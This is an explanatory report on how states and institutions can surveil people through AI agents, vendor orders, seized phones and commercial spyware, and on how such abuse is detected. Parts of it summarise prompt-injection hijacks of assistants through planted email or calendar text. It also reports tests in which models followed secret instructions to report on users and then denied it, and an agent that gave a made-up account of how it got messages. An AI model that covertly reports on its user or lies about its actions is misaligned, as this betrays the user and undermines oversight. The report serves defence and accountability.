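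Estonia's government has a larger role in its assistant, the AI Leap app for schools. The app runs on ChatGPT Edu, and a team that includes the education ministry has tailored it for Estonian pupils, as Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. It has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools. About half of their 20,000 students were using it by May 2026, according to Fintech Baltic.

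Estonia also set legal safeguards for the app. According to Apolitical, students got access in late January 2026, several months after their teachers, because schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December 2025. OpenAI and Google signed agreements not to train models on student data and to store it in agreed data centres, according to The Innovator. The head of the foundation that runs AI Leap told Thian that the national data protection agency was watching the project closely. He also described a debate over whether researchers could ethically use the pupils' data, and said the government was moving carefully.

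There is no sign that Estonia uses the app to watch pupils' politics. But the agreements with OpenAI and Google mainly limit what those companies do with the data. To judge whether the app is private, a student would also need to know what teachers, the foundation and the ministry can read, and who can change the instructions. Estonia has regulators and courts that can ask such questions, but a government without them could supply a very similar app, and its students would have much less chance of learning the answers.

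Neither programme gives everyone an on-device agent with standing access to their messages. A chatbot can access what people type or upload and any accounts they connect. That can still be revealing, especially if a teenager asks about religion, sexuality or a protest.

Supplying an agent is also a difficult way to spy on a particular dissident, because the target has to use it. An exiled activist would probably refuse an assistant from the government they fled. A civil servant, a reporter at a state broadcaster or a student at a public university may have to use it if their work or coursework depends on it. For a reporter, the more immediate danger may be that a source inside such an institution reads the reporter's messages on a work computer.

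## When a state orders the vendor or seizes the device

An employer can give secret instructions only to an agent it supplies, but a state can also compel access to an agent that someone chose for themselves, by giving orders to the vendor or seizing the device.

### What a state can demand of a vendor

A state can order a vendor to hand over existing records, pass on new data as it arrives, or change its software.

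Stored records are the easiest for a vendor to provide. If the vendor can read a user's chats and memories, its staff only have to find the account and export them. To pass on new data, the vendor has to copy each request, and whatever the agent reads to answer it, while its servers are processing them. This is fairly simple if the agent runs in the cloud, but if it runs entirely on the phone, the vendor never receives the data.

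A state could order the vendor to create software that doesn't yet exist, such as a version that copies one person's messages or an update that removes a protection for everyone. This is the most far-reaching demand, because a changed agent could start keeping or sending data that the original didn't.

### Warrants for prompts

US federal agents obtained the first known warrant for ChatGPT user data in September 2025, while investigating child abuse websites. They knew the sites' administrator only by a username, but he had told an undercover agent about some of his conversations with ChatGPT. One prompt was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify whoever had sent that prompt on about April 18, 2025. OpenAI apparently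 complied by sending a spreadsheet, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025). The spreadsheet's contents are not public.

Investigators use most warrants to seek evidence about a named suspect, but with a reverse warrant they describe something a person did and ask a company who did it. Pfefferkorn thinks this one was narrow enough, because the details could hardly match more than one account, but the next might not be. She asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protesting, and whether prosecutors would look for a friendly judge to approve a broader search. A state looking for a leaker could also want to identify everyone who had asked an assistant about a particular document.

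The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) explains that the FBI already knew whose account it wanted in that case. She argues that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on data held by communications companies, requires a warrant for both prompts and replies. The OpenAI warrant application cited that law, though she acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from an email template.

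The constitutional position is less settled. American courts have long held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether this applies to chatbot histories. In June the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location history from a company (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). An agent's memory can be at least as revealing as a list of places, so the same reasoning seems likely to cover it. But Pfefferkorn, writing before the decision, doubted that any result would settle the question for AI, because many lower courts had read the previous major ruling narrowly.

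Where judges approve whatever the security service requests, a warrant requirement gives a reporter little protection, and the vendor's willingness to refuse matters more. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) says it will disclose data only through valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms, except in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Under the policy, OpenAI can answer some foreign orders directly, while others have to go through the American or Irish legal system. OpenAI also promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or it sees an exceptional reason to wait.

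### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on government requests for user data. Content requests cover prompts, replies or files, while non-content requests cover details such as a user's name or email address. Companies may disclose data in an emergency without the usual legal process.

| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
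|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose more than elevenfold in a year and a half, from 71 in its report for late 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Content requests about doubled in the latest six months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, or 83%, covering 84 accounts.

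These numbers are still tiny for a product that had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which suggests that governments rarely ask OpenAI about an ordinary user. They are much weaker evidence about the risk to a reporter whom a government is already investigating. OpenAI's headline figures also don't show which countries made the requests or how many targets were journalists.

Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, but for only 7 of the 20 non-content requests. It encourages agencies to go directly to the customer where possible. When an employer supplies the agent, the customer is presumably the employer. If police wanted a ministry clerk's chats, the ministry rather than the clerk might therefore decide whether to resist.

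Neither company's figures show how often governments obtain agent records from Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Those companies also hold mail, photos or backups, and a demand for someone's whole account could include an agent's records even if investigators did not think to ask for them.

### Data as it arrives

American wiretap law allows live interception. Federal and state laws limit an original order to 30 days, though a judge can extend it, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. The average original order in 2025 lasted the full 30 days.

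In 2015 the Justice Department obtained a court order for real-time access to a suspect's iMessages, but Apple said its encryption made this impossible. Apple later handed over the suspect's iCloud backups, according to The Verge's summary of a *New York Times* report. This gave investigators old messages, which Apple could read in the backups, but not new ones as they arrived.

An agent in the cloud could make that refusal much harder. If Muse reads someone's Signal notifications and Meta's servers process the text, Meta may be able to supply messages that Signal cannot, and the order would go to Meta even though it took no part in sending them. How much Meta produced would depend on how often the agent read the messages. An assistant that summarises mail once a day would reveal new mail only that often, while an always-on agent could come close to an implant that continuously uploads new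 messages. It isn't clear how American courts would apply wiretap law to either kind of agent.

### Britain's secret order to Apple

The best public example of an order to change a service comes from Britain, where the government can issue a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Liberty (2026), a British civil liberties group, describes these notices as secret orders that make a company change its services so that the state can use its surveillance powers.

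In February 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice covering data stored in iCloud by users worldwide. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data only on the user's devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can read a backup if a court orders it to. A few weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering the option to new users in Britain.

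Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* gives a timeline of what followed. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and issued another aimed at British users. Soon afterwards, a tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026.

Throughout this period, the government refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple one. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal did not think confirmation would tell adversaries anything they couldn't find elsewhere. The tribunal did not rule on whether the notice is lawful, a question it expects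 to hear in the first half of 2027.

The notice's contents are still secret. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) says it appears at least to require Apple to keep access to users' data in decrypted form. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had been helping the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". But Apple has no such ability for accounts with Advanced Data Protection. It would have to get the keys back or stop offering the option, and it seems to have complied by doing the latter.

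People in Britain who already had the option still had it on November 21, 2026. Apple had said they would eventually need to turn it off to keep using iCloud, but had not set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple still offered it in other countries.

British users could at least see that the feature had been withdrawn, and could move their most sensitive files elsewhere. A quiet change to one person's software would give that person no such warning.

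### Orders aimed at an agent

None of the public orders described here required a vendor to make an AI agent work against its user. They were for existing records, live messages or the ability to decrypt stored data. This is weak evidence about states' secret demands, because Britain went almost two years without even confirming that Apple's notice existed.

In a letter quoted by the three judges in the case (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), two members of the US Congress said that Britain allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general about the dispute, but barred it from discussing the matter in more detail with Congress. A company under similar restrictions would probably be unable to warn a journalist.

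Turning an agent against someone might also require less engineering than weakening encryption. The vendor of a cloud agent already controls its standing instructions, and may be able to change them for a single account without sending anything to the user's phone. The tests of supplier-controlled agents showed that many models follow instructions to report on their users. A vendor ordered to do this would therefore find it harder to argue that compliance is technically impossible.

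The vendor could still argue that the order was unlawful. In the British case, Apple questions whether the 2016 act gives the government any power to regulate the privacy and security services a company offers. A ruling for Apple could also limit orders concerning agents. If the government won, it would remain unclear how far such orders may go, because requiring a company to keep the ability to decrypt a backup is very different from requiring it to make an assistant watch its owner.

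### What a vendor cannot hand over

A vendor cannot hand over data it never received, has deleted or cannot decrypt. Processing requests on the device is the simplest way to keep data from the vendor, but many agents need larger models than a phone can run.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to give data on Apple's servers some of the privacy it would have on a phone. Before sending a request, the phone checks cryptographic evidence of what software a server is running. It encrypts the request so that only servers running software on a public list can read it. Apple publishes the software for researchers to examine, and says the servers delete the data after answering. Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which handles some of WhatsApp's AI features, use broadly similar protections.

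If these systems work as described, an order for stored requests would produce nothing, and staff could not copy new requests without changing the software. But the systems protect requests only during processing, and the product may save data afterwards. Siri's conversations sync through iCloud, so their privacy also depends on who holds the encryption keys there. Some cloud agents lack this protection altogether. Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine, which keeps users apart from one another but does not by itself stop Meta from reading what is on the machine.

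Short retention limits how far back an order can reach. An order would expose much less about someone whose chats Google deletes after 72 hours than about someone on the 18-month default. But a court can override a deletion promise. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats after 30 days, but in June 2025 it disclosed that a court had ordered it to stop, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order* (2025). The order came from a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times*, not from a police investigation, and covered even chats users had marked as temporary. While it applied, users who deleted a chat about a source could not make OpenAI erase it on schedule. The court later scaled back the order, but lawyers could still demand the data OpenAI had already kept, according to Best Lawyers.

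Police can also interrupt deletion without a lawsuit. If American investigators ask, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and for another 90 if they ask again. It says it may tell the user about the request, but does not promise to.

Google has shown that a company can end one type of legal demand by redesigning its product. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, which cover every phone near a place at a certain time, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google then changed how it stored location history so that it could no longer answer them. Pfefferkorn thinks AI companies should learn from this. They can do the same where no law forces them to keep data in a form they can search, but Britain's notice to Apple appears to be an attempt to force it to keep that kind of access.

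The main design promises also differ in how well outsiders can check them and how well they would hold up if a state ordered the vendor to change the software.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What an order to change the software could do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works only on the device | Researchers can examine the software and watch what the device sends, though this takes skill. | An update could start sending data. Researchers would be much less likely to notice if it went to only one person. |
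| Protected servers keep nothing | Researchers can compare published server software with the vendor's description. | The vendor would have to list the new server software publicly or change the phone's check as well. |
| The vendor deletes records quickly | Very little. Users have to trust the vendor or its auditors. | The vendor could keep records longer with no visible change. |
| Only the user holds the keys | Users can see whether the option exists. Researchers can study how the device handles the keys. | The vendor could withdraw the option, as Apple did in Britain, or change the software that handles the keys. |

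None of these promises would fully hold under such an order, because the vendor also writes the software that enforces them. Unlike a deletion promise, the better designs make a change to that software harder to hide, which gives the vendor a practical argument against making it and gives researchers a chance to find it.

### Messages that outlived Signal

A state that has a phone may be able to extract its data without the vendor's help. In a 2026 trial, the FBI presented Signal messages it had recovered from a defendant's iPhone after the app had been deleted. The case arose from a July 2025 incident at an immigration detention centre in Alvarado, Texas, where people set off fireworks and vandalised property and one person shot a police officer. According to 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect’s Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database*, it was the first prosecution over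 alleged "Antifa" activities since President Trump designated that loose label a terrorist organisation.

The FBI recovered Signal messages from an iPhone without breaking Signal's encryption. When a message arrived, the phone displayed its text in a notification and saved a copy in an operating system database. Techlore's *How the FBI Read Signal Messages Without Breaking Signal* (2026) explains that Signal has no control over that database, so removing the app left the copies in place. Investigators recovered only incoming messages, because phones don't show notifications for outgoing ones. Signal already had a setting that kept message text out of notifications, but users had to know why they might want to use it.

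Apple fixed the problem on April 22, 2026. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026) describes a logging fault that could leave notifications on the device after the system had marked them for deletion. According to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*, Apple said the update also removes notifications already saved this way. Techlore's *Your Deleted Signal Messages Were Never Really Gone* reports that a fix for older devices followed. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Fixes iOS Notification Bug Exposing Deleted Messages* notes that Apple did not say how long the retained data could remain accessible.

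Shelton points out in *Even after deleting the app, FBI copies Signal messages from iPhone* that the problem could affect any app that sends notifications, not only Signal. Two people who had set their Signal messages to disappear might still have left copies on a phone that neither thought to check.

Agent records could cause the same problem on a larger scale. Deleting a message in Signal won't necessarily delete what an assistant has saved from it, and fixing the notification database wouldn't remove a summary that an agent had already made from a notification. Apple could treat the retained notifications as a mistake to fix, because its system had marked them for deletion, but an agent that remembers a conversation for months may be working as its maker intended.

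### Spyware installed in custody

Police can also add something to a phone before they return it. The best-documented cases come from Serbia, Russia and Kenya.

Amnesty International (2024) examined the phone of Slaviša Milanov, an independent journalist in Serbia. While the police had the phone, someone unlocked it with a tool made by the Israeli company Cellebrite and installed NoviSpy, spyware that can collect personal data and remotely switch on the microphone or camera. Amnesty International's *Serbia* concludes that the police and the domestic intelligence agency infected people's phones during detention or police interviews.

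The Russian case involved Kirill Parubets, a programmer whom the authorities accused of sending money to Ukraine. Officers searched his flat, beat him to get his phone's password and detained him for 15 days. The Federal Security Service threatened him with life imprisonment as it tried to recruit him as an informant, and it returned his phone at its headquarters. Parubets noticed a strange notification on the phone, and Citizen Lab's *Something to Remember Us By* (2024) confirmed that it contained spyware disguised as a call-recording app. The spyware could track his location, record his calls and keystrokes, and read messages from encrypted apps.

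Kenyan police arrested a group of filmmakers on May 2, 2025, in connection with a documentary about the country's youth uprising. The Record reports that the authorities released Bryan Adagala and Nicholas Wambugu the next day but kept their phones until July 10. Citizen Lab found that someone had installed FlexiSPY on both phones around May 21, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Spyware installed on Kenyan filmmakers’ phones in police custody* (2025). Citizen Lab's *Not Safe for Politics* also describes the case.

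FlexiSPY is a consumer product that its maker markets to parents and employers. John Scott-Railton, who helped confirm the infections, said it is easier to detect than spyware that only states can buy, but has similar capabilities once installed. Someone with the phone in hand could therefore do much of what Pegasus does without paying for a remote exploit. Citizen Lab makes the same general point about the Russian case, where the officers also had the password.

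The evidence linking these infections to custody is strong, because the dates match and the owners did not have their phones. The evidence about who ordered them is somewhat weaker. In Kenya, for instance, the claim that the government installed the spyware came from the filmmakers' lawyer, though few other people could have had access.

### What an unlocked agent would add

An officer with an unlocked phone can read its messages whether or not the phone has an agent. Police have already used chatbot histories found this way. In an American vandalism case, police said the suspect gave them his passcode and agreed to a search. They then found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

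A personal agent could hold much more than that. The officer might get a searchable summary of several years of conversations, facts the agent had inferred about the owner's friends, and account information not stored on the phone. If the agent could still send messages, the officer might be able to contact a source in the owner's name, as Candiru's operators could.

A fingerprint or face check on the agent would help against a thief but offer much less protection from officers who can force the owner to unlock it. The treatment of Parubets shows how far some officers will go to get a password.

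The time an agent saves would matter most during a short stop at a border or a protest. The Kenyan authorities had the filmmakers' phones for almost ten weeks, long enough to search them thoroughly without an AI assistant. An agent would also stop being useful to the officer once the phone went back to its owner, unless the officer had kept some other form of access. FlexiSPY keeps working after the phone is returned, so a police force that wants to know whom a filmmaker calls next month would still have a reason to install spyware, even if it had already learned everything about last year from the filmmaker's agent.

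The safest place for an agent's records therefore depends on the user's situation. Keeping them on the phone protects an exiled activist from an order to the vendor, provided the government they fled cannot reach the phone. For someone whom local police could arrest tomorrow, the phone may be the least safe place to keep records, and a foreign company that insists on proper legal process may be harder to coerce than the user. But keeping the records in the cloud does not protect that user if police can open them from the unlocked phone.

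## How spyware is found, and what an abused agent leaves behind

Investigators could show that someone had installed FlexiSPY on the Kenyan filmmakers' phones, and roughly when, because spyware leaves traces on the device it infects. An AI agent that someone uses to spy on its user leaves different traces, many of them on computers the user can't examine.

### From a suspicion to a match

An investigation usually starts when something suggests that a phone may have spyware on it. Amnesty International's *Android Intrusion Logging as a new source of data* (2026) gives several examples: a warning from Google or Meta, the seizure of a phone, an unexplained leak of private information, and the discovery that attackers have targeted a colleague. The owner then lets an analyst copy whatever the phone has recorded.

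Android phones used to keep very little evidence of spyware. Android stores system messages in a fixed amount of space, overwriting old ones as new ones arrive, and keeps a limited number of crash reports. Developers designed these records to help them fix software, not to find intruders. *Android Intrusion Logs*, by Gillies and Carthy-Wilmot, says that the logs lasted only hours and that spyware was good at removing its traces. Both work for iVerify, which sells phone security, but Amnesty describes the same problem. People often contact its researchers months or years after a suspected attack.

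The analyst compares the surviving records with traces from earlier cases, known as indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of spyware servers and the names of malicious apps. Amnesty's Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT) automates the comparison. MVT's *Check Android Intrusion Logs* explains that a match produces a critical alert with the time of the event. The toolkit also puts other events on a timeline, which might show that someone unlocked a phone and installed an app while the police had the phone.

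A match can lead to the company behind the spyware. Osservatorio Nessuno found that most of the web addresses linked to UltraMob, the Italian spyware that posed as a network utility, led to a single rented server. Some of these addresses imitated phone companies, and others belonged to Robco's own domain. The Hacker News adds that a shared administrator tied both Robco and the iPhone app's publisher to a third company.

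Investigators can identify a spyware seller from shared servers, but finding the customer is harder because several governments may buy from the same seller. Citizen Lab linked Kouloglou's infections to seven other cases but did not name a government.

### A log designed for investigators

In May 2026, Google released Intrusion Logging, an optional part of Android's Advanced Protection Mode. Amnesty, which advised on the design, calls it the first feature from a major device maker built specifically to help investigators detect advanced attacks.

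The log records when someone unlocks the phone, installs or removes an app, or copies files over USB. It also records which internet addresses the phone contacts and, in many cases, which app contacted them. This would help in a case like Milanov's, where police returned a phone with spyware on it. Even if the officers later removed the spyware, the log would still show that they had installed it.

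The phone encrypts the log and uploads it about once a day. According to Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection*, Google keeps it for 12 months but cannot read it. Nobody, including the user, can delete it sooner, so an intruder can't erase entries already uploaded.

The feature has several limits:

- The user has to turn it on before the attack.
- It requires Android 16 and a Google account, and at launch it worked only on Google's Pixel phones.
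- The phone may record fewer events when it is very busy, and some Chrome settings keep website lookups out of the log.
- Kouloglou learned of his second infection more than three years later, by which time a 12-month log would have expired unless he had saved a copy.

The log can also put its owner at risk. It includes the sites someone visits in Chrome's Incognito mode, though not the specific pages. Google says users can download and decrypt the log on any Android device signed in to their account, although Reporter ohne Grenzen's *Digital Security Lab* describes the encryption key as staying on the user's device. Google also warns that the law in some places may require users to provide access. Police who force an activist to hand over a password may therefore get a year of browsing history.

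### How companies warn people

Apple has sent threat notifications since 2021. A warning now appears on the iPhone's lock screen and in its settings, and Apple sends an email and puts a banner on the user's account page. Apple says a genuine warning never asks the user to click a link or install anything, and that users can check it by signing in to their account page themselves. It recommends contacting the Digital Security Helpline run by Access Now, a digital rights group.

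Apple calls these high-confidence alerts but says it can't be certain. It doesn't name a suspected attacker. It also doesn't explain what triggered a warning, because this could help attackers avoid detection, so outside experts have to examine the phone without knowing what Apple saw. TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* (2026) stresses that an alert means suspected targeting, not a confirmed infection.

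Apple's August 2026 spyware warnings went to users in 110 countries. An earlier round, in April 2024, reached 92, according to Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024). In Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026), John Scott-Railton calls the scale and geographic spread of public posts about the August warnings "pretty unprecedented" and says many more recipients will never come forward. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware* reports that Access Now and iVerify received a surge of requests for help.

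The country counts are poor evidence of how much spyware use has grown. Apple reports how many countries its warnings reached but not how many people, so a country with one recipient counts the same as a country with a thousand. Better detection could also produce more warnings without any increase in attacks.

Google and Meta send warnings too, and Amnesty says these have helped people seek help sooner. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, also learns about attacks from its users. WhatsApp (2026) said in June that it had investigated users' reports and disrupted NSO-linked attempts to trick people into opening malicious links. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WhatsApp catches mercenary spyware attack* adds that WhatsApp found the attackers creating test accounts and groups. WhatsApp could discover this without reading encrypted messages, because it can see how accounts behave and users can show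 it what they received.

A company may know which accounts attackers reached without knowing whose they are. In April, WhatsApp counted 200 users affected by a fake iPhone version of its app, but The Next Web (2026) reports that the company could not yet confirm whether any of them were journalists or members of civil society.

### What a clean result means

A clean result means the analyst found no known traces in the records that survived. It doesn't rule out spyware that researchers have never seen, or an infection whose traces the phone has overwritten. According to MVT's documentation, public indicators alone can't show that a device is uncompromised. Some laboratories also have private indicators, so their checks can find more than a check with public lists.

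How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how likely an infection was beforehand. If *p* is that earlier probability and *d* is the share of infections the check detects, then the probability that a phone is infected despite a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose a spyware check detects 60% of infections, an invented figure, and never wrongly reports one. For a reporter with no particular reason for suspicion and a 5% chance of infection, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. For an activist who has received Apple's warning and has a 50% chance of infection, a clean result still leaves a chance of about 29%, so the activist should keep taking precautions.

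### How UltraMob passed review

The iPhone version of UltraMob, MySupport, appeared in Apple's App Store on March 31, 2026. Fewer than 5,000 people downloaded it, and most were probably never spied on. The spying functions stayed off until the user entered a code, which the operators probably gave only to chosen targets. Anyone without the code, including Apple's reviewers, would have seen a tool for checking phone coverage. ThreatRoundup's *Italian Spyware Posed as a Signal Checker on Apple’s App Store* (2026) says the app even included a list of more than 100,000 Italian cell towers.

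Osservatorio Nessuno's analysts started with the fake phone-company sites, which they were already studying. One address in that network led them to an Apple shortcut, a small automated routine, containing the app's name. They found the app in the App Store, took it apart and discovered the address of the spyware's server hidden inside. Apple removed the app after a report from Amnesty, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *For months, malware stayed on Apple’s App Store*.

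The direct evidence of spying covers only part of the app's time in the store. The analysts examined four versions, the oldest released on September 4. ThreatRoundup dates the ability to read WhatsApp to the last one, released on September 30, around the time Apple removed the app. Earlier versions may well have been able to record sound or collect contacts, but the published analysis doesn't establish that.

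Apple says it evaluated more than 9.1 million app submissions in 2025 and rejected over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. These figures show that its reviewers catch many such apps, but not how many they miss. Heer (2026) points out in *Government Malware Was Just Sitting in Apple’s App Store for Months* that outsiders don't know how unusual UltraMob was.

UltraMob also shows why analysts need more than one kind of indicator. A common one is a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Each phone-company version of the Android app had a different hash, so a list of hashes could easily miss some versions. Server addresses and the certificate used to sign the apps were more useful. The Android spyware could also replace itself with an empty app, leaving much less to find on the phone. If the owner had turned on Intrusion Logging, it should have kept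 a record of the earlier installation.

Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty's Security Lab, told 404 Media that there isn't a very clear line between the data some invasive but legitimate apps collect and what a spyware operator wants. Analysts could still call UltraMob spyware because it had a hidden purpose and a hidden server, but an abused agent may have neither.

### The same questions for an agent

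Suppose a reporter has Intrusion Logging turned on when an email containing planted text makes her assistant search her messages. The log would show the assistant starting and connecting to its maker's servers, as it does every day. Google's list of logged events does not include what an app read or which text it acted on. MVT would have nothing to match, because the app, its servers and its permissions are all genuine.

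The log could still help in some cases. When researchers made Gemini start a Zoom call, an intrusion log would probably have shown Zoom opening, though not why. If a hijacked agent contacted an attacker's server directly from the phone, the log should show the server's address. But an agent running in the vendor's cloud contacts the server from there, as happened in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, so the phone has no record of the connection.

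The planted text may be the best evidence left with the user. ShadowLeak required a malicious email, which would have stayed in the victim's inbox unless someone deleted it. Analysts could search mailboxes for wording from known attacks, much as MVT looks for known server addresses. But a list of known wording would go out of date quickly, because attackers can change the wording even more easily than UltraMob's makers could produce new versions of their app. Finding the email would also prove only that someone had attempted an attack, not that it had worked.

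To show that the attempt worked, an analyst needs to know what the agent read, whose instruction it was following and where it sent the result. This record has to come from software that logs each action as it happens, because the agent's own account can be false. Muse gave a made-up explanation of how it had obtained one user's messages, and models that researchers had instructed to conceal their reports usually denied making them.

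### What the products keep

Most of the records users can see are conversation histories, which were not designed to preserve evidence of an attack. A history may show that a user asked for a summary of her mail and received one. It is not clear that any of the main assistants also shows her every message it opened to write the summary, or which text led to each action.

Gemini's activity history is among the better documented. The screenshots Gemini takes while operating other apps could show an action the user never requested. Turning off this history limits what a state can demand later, but a reporter who does so and becomes suspicious after a week has probably lost the evidence.

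Siri AI and ChatGPT also save conversations. A saved conversation would be useful if it included the agent's searches and messages, but much less useful if it had only the final answer.

The most complete record of what Muse has done is probably in Meta's cloud, where the agent runs. Tests like those Reuters ran with Signal messages can show what an agent is able to do, but not what it did on a particular day.

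People who run OpenClaw themselves may have a full history of the agent's activity on their own computer. This helps an analyst, but an intruder who controls the computer could read the history and might be able to alter it. Screenshots saved by Windows Recall may also happen to show an agent at work, but they wouldn't show anything that happened off screen.

In a workplace, an assistant's records often belong to the employer that deployed it. If an outsider hijacked a ministry clerk's assistant, the ministry's compliance staff might be able to work out what happened by searching its Copilot logs. But if the ministry itself had told the assistant to report on her, the people who ordered the surveillance would hold the best evidence of it.

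There seems to be no public tool like MVT for examining agents. According to MVT's documentation, Google is expected to add more types of event to Intrusion Logging, and agent actions would be a useful addition. But if the log copied the messages the agent had read, it would be much more sensitive than a list of internet addresses.

### What a vendor can see

An agent's vendor may detect an attack that no single victim could. One user might delete a strange calendar invitation, while the vendor might see the same text reach 300 accounts and several of those users' agents then contact a website they have never used before. The vendor can then block the text and change its servers for everyone at once, as Google did after researchers hijacked Gemini through notifications.

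Reviewing sessions works best against attacks on many people. Suppose a vendor's staff review one in every thousand sessions, chosen at random. If an attack affects 5,000 sessions, the chance that they see at least one is over 99%. If it affects ten sessions belonging to one reporter, the chance is about 1%. Automated checks can cover every session and should do much better, but they are best at recognising patterns that have occurred before, and a state interested in one person has little reason to produce such a pattern.

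Privacy protections can also make detection harder. If Apple's staff can't read requests on Private Cloud Compute, they can't search them for planted text. But WhatsApp found the NSO-linked attempts without being able to read encrypted chats, and an assistant could check for planted text on the phone. A vendor that promises not to see users' data will have to depend more on such checks and on reports from users.

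Outsiders also have little way to verify what vendors find. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. That may well be true, but Microsoft was relying mainly on evidence that only it and perhaps its customers could examine. When Apple warns a user, outside laboratories can at least check the phone, but after a cloud attack they may have only an email to examine.

It is unclear whether a vendor would tell victims that their assistant had been hijacked. Apple describes its threat notifications as warnings about mercenary spyware, and its guidance does not mention hijacked assistants. A vendor could fix a flaw on its servers and protect everyone without telling the few people whose messages had already been stolen.

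Vendor-side detection doesn't help when a secret order makes the vendor carry out the surveillance. The vendor may have a complete record of what its agent sent to the state but be legally barred from showing it to anyone. Researchers could still discover a change to software they can inspect, but probably not a change to one account's standing instructions in the cloud.

The table compares the routes by the evidence each is likely to leave.

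| Route | Who could notice | From what record | Would the victim be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware | The phone's maker, an app company or a forensic laboratory | Phone logs, known server addresses, account activity | Sometimes. Apple, Google and Meta send warnings, but they miss some attacks. |
| Planted text, agent acting on the device | The user, the vendor or an analyst | The planted text, the agent's history, possibly connections in the phone's log | Possibly. There is no well-established system of warnings. |
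| Planted text, agent acting in the cloud | Mainly the vendor | The vendor's server logs, and the planted text if it is still in the user's mail or calendar | Only if the vendor detects it and chooses to say so |
| Malware that steals agent records or logins | An analyst, or the companies whose accounts the thief uses | Traces of the malware, unfamiliar logins | Often, if a company sends login alerts |
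| Secret instructions from a deployer | The deployer's own staff, possibly the vendor | The standing instructions and the log of messages sent | Probably not, unless someone leaks it or the law requires disclosure |
| Legal demand for stored records | The vendor | The order and the vendor's record of what it disclosed | Sometimes, depending on the vendor's policy and the law |
| Secret order to change the agent | The vendor, or researchers if the change affects software they can inspect | Published software, or the vendor's internal records | Probably not while the order is secret |
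| Search of an unlocked phone | The owner or an analyst | Unlocking times, USB transfers, and any questions the searcher left in the agent's history | The owner usually knows someone took the phone, but not what they read. |
| A correspondent's agent | The correspondent or their vendor | Records on the correspondent's device or account | Only if the correspondent finds out and passes it on |

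## Whether agents make surveillance cheaper

A government that spies on someone through their phone risks getting caught. It also has to pay to get into the phone, keep its access, collect the data, transfer it off the phone and read it.

AI agents probably make surveillance cheaper for an institution that supplies them to its own people, and for a state that can order a vendor to hand over records. Hijacking someone's agent to copy their messages may well cost less than using commercial spyware, but nobody has published what it would cost a state, and it works only on people who run a vulnerable agent. A government that already owns good spyware would probably save little by switching to hijacking.

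### What governments pay for spyware

Spyware companies don't advertise their prices, so the publicly known prices come from leaked offers and a court case. The companies usually charge by the number of devices a customer can watch at once, so a customer that stops watching one person can watch someone else instead.

Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) describes a leaked Candiru offer of €16 million for unlimited infection attempts, with only ten devices monitored at a time. For another €1.5 million, the customer could monitor 15 more devices and infect devices in one more country. For €5.5 million, it could monitor 25 more and infect devices in five more countries. Signal message collection and a remote shell were add-ons. The shell, priced at €1.5 million, would let the operator run any program on the target's computer and, Citizen Lab warns, plant incriminating files there.

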